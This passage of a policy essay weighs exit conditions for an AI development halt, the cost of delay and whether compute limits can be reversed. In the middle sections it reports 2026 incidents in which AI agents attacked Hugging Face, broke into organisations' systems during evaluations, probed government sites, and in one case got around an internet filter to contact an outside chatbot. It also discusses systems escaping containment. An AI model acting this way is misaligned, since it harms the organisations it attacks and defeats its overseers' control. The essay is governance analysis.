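Such a rule can postpone the need for an exit, but it cannot continue indefinitely, because the cutoff for unmonitored clusters has to fall with the limit. MIRI's cutoff of 16 H100 chips would fall to one chip after two and a half years of threefold annual progress, or after about eight months at sixtyfold. Peter Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

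#### MIRI's conditions

The MIRI proposal has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several conditions hold:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in the field.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

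Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They prefer an agreement that could last for decades, because leaders could still end it early if they came to believe a shorter halt was acceptable.

None of these conditions specifies a number of FLOP, which is an advantage. Methods that deserved such confidence would probably come with an estimate of the compute they needed, and governments could use it to set the project's limit. If the restrictions then ended gradually for everyone, rather than only for the project, Kosoy's problem would return.

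The conditions are also vague, and either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought the conditions had been met. A good record on weaker systems might not convince either country. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof before lifting restrictions, because a high fixed standard doesn't account for what happens during the wait.

### The pauses of 2026

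Two companies provided a small example of conditional exits in 2026 when they paused parts of their work after safety incidents, though no compute limit required them to.

After discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during faulty evaluations, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

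On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead links the wider pause to earlier incidents. It also reports that OpenAI would not resume until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

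The episode gives some support to the case for learning from intermediate systems, because the failures were visible, nobody died, and both companies changed their plans within weeks. It also shows that a decision to restart proves little about safety, since OpenAI had judged for itself that it was safe to continue and a different safeguard failed soon afterwards. An outside reviewer might also have missed the weak filter, but would have had less to gain from a quick restart.

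Competition can also weaken a company's exit condition. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A binding limit on everyone would remove much of this pressure, but it might have to last for years, whereas the companies' pauses lasted weeks.

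### How much does waiting cost?

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, argues that long delays are harder to justify than they seem. He considers only people alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, would raise their life expectancy if

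(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This number is the point at which life expectancy stops increasing, and not a recommendation to accept such a risk. It leaves out people's dislike of gambling with their lives, and the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower.

Bostrom's later models include both. In these models, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the initial risk is low, and to delay by less than ten years if it is high. The best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but still worthwhile, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances.

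Carlsmith accepts that delay is harmful but thinks Bostrom overestimates the harm. Bostrom's figure of 40 years corresponds to an annual death risk of 2.5%. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On these figures, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, even if safe superintelligence would eliminate all other dangers.

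These differences greatly affect how long it is worth waiting. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of research reduces the remaining risk by a twentieth, so the first year lowers it from 20% to 19%. With a 2.5% background risk, waiting even one year isn't worthwhile. With 0.75%, it is worth waiting about nine years, until the risk of catastrophe from launching is below 13%. With 0.1%, it is worth waiting about 46 years, until that risk is below 2%.

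Over a long delay, the right figure for people alive today probably lies between Bostrom's and Carlsmith's, since many of them are young and their death rate will rise as they age. But Bostrom's analysis deliberately leaves out future generations. If they matter a great deal, as Carlsmith believes, the 0.1% figure is more relevant, and several years of delay are easy to justify. The background risk could also rise during a halt, for example if existing AI made biological weapons easier to develop.

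Neither calculation justifies moving slowly through the DRF–ARF gap. Time spent below DRF can reduce the risk from misaligned AI if researchers use it well. The same amount of time in the gap allows just as many ordinary deaths and adds the danger that somebody will build unaligned TAI.

Bostrom's preferred schedule, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", conflicts more directly with a limit below DRF. He would move quickly until a system capable of AGI exists, then pause before deploying it. He expects safety work to progress fastest in the first weeks or months of that pause, when researchers can study the real system, and still fairly fast for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at this stage lasts between a few months and a few years.

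Bostrom's schedule assumes that developers can keep the system under control while they study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a system can do harm before anyone decides to launch it. If a transformative system escaped in the same way, the pause would come too late. Bostrom's schedule is attractive if developers can contain the system, but otherwise Kosoy's is.

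### Can governments reverse a mistake?

Peter Barnett's analysis suggests that a government may not be able to undo the effects of raising a limit by lowering it again. This weakens one reason for thinking that raising it in small steps is cautious. Barnett studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classifies each development by how hard it would be to reverse. He considers the influence of AI companies reversible and the spread of untracked chips hard to reverse. He considers continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

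A dangerous model is hard to get rid of because it is software. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The parameters of the largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government. Authorities would therefore have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, including on small clusters that a compute limit would normally ignore.

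If a government raised a limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer used the extra compute to train a dangerous learned optimiser, restoring the old limit would prevent another but would not remove the first. A small increase is therefore reversible only if nothing dangerous happens before the government reverses it. Barnett warns that a point of no return may approach without a clear sign, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

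He concludes that governments should act early, while most AI chips are still in a few large data centres and only a few companies can make them. His recommendations include tracking chips, developing ways to monitor their use, and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities. None of these requires a halt, and they would be just as useful after a government had begun to lift one, because the government could see who was using the additional compute and have some chance of stopping a dangerous run before it finished.
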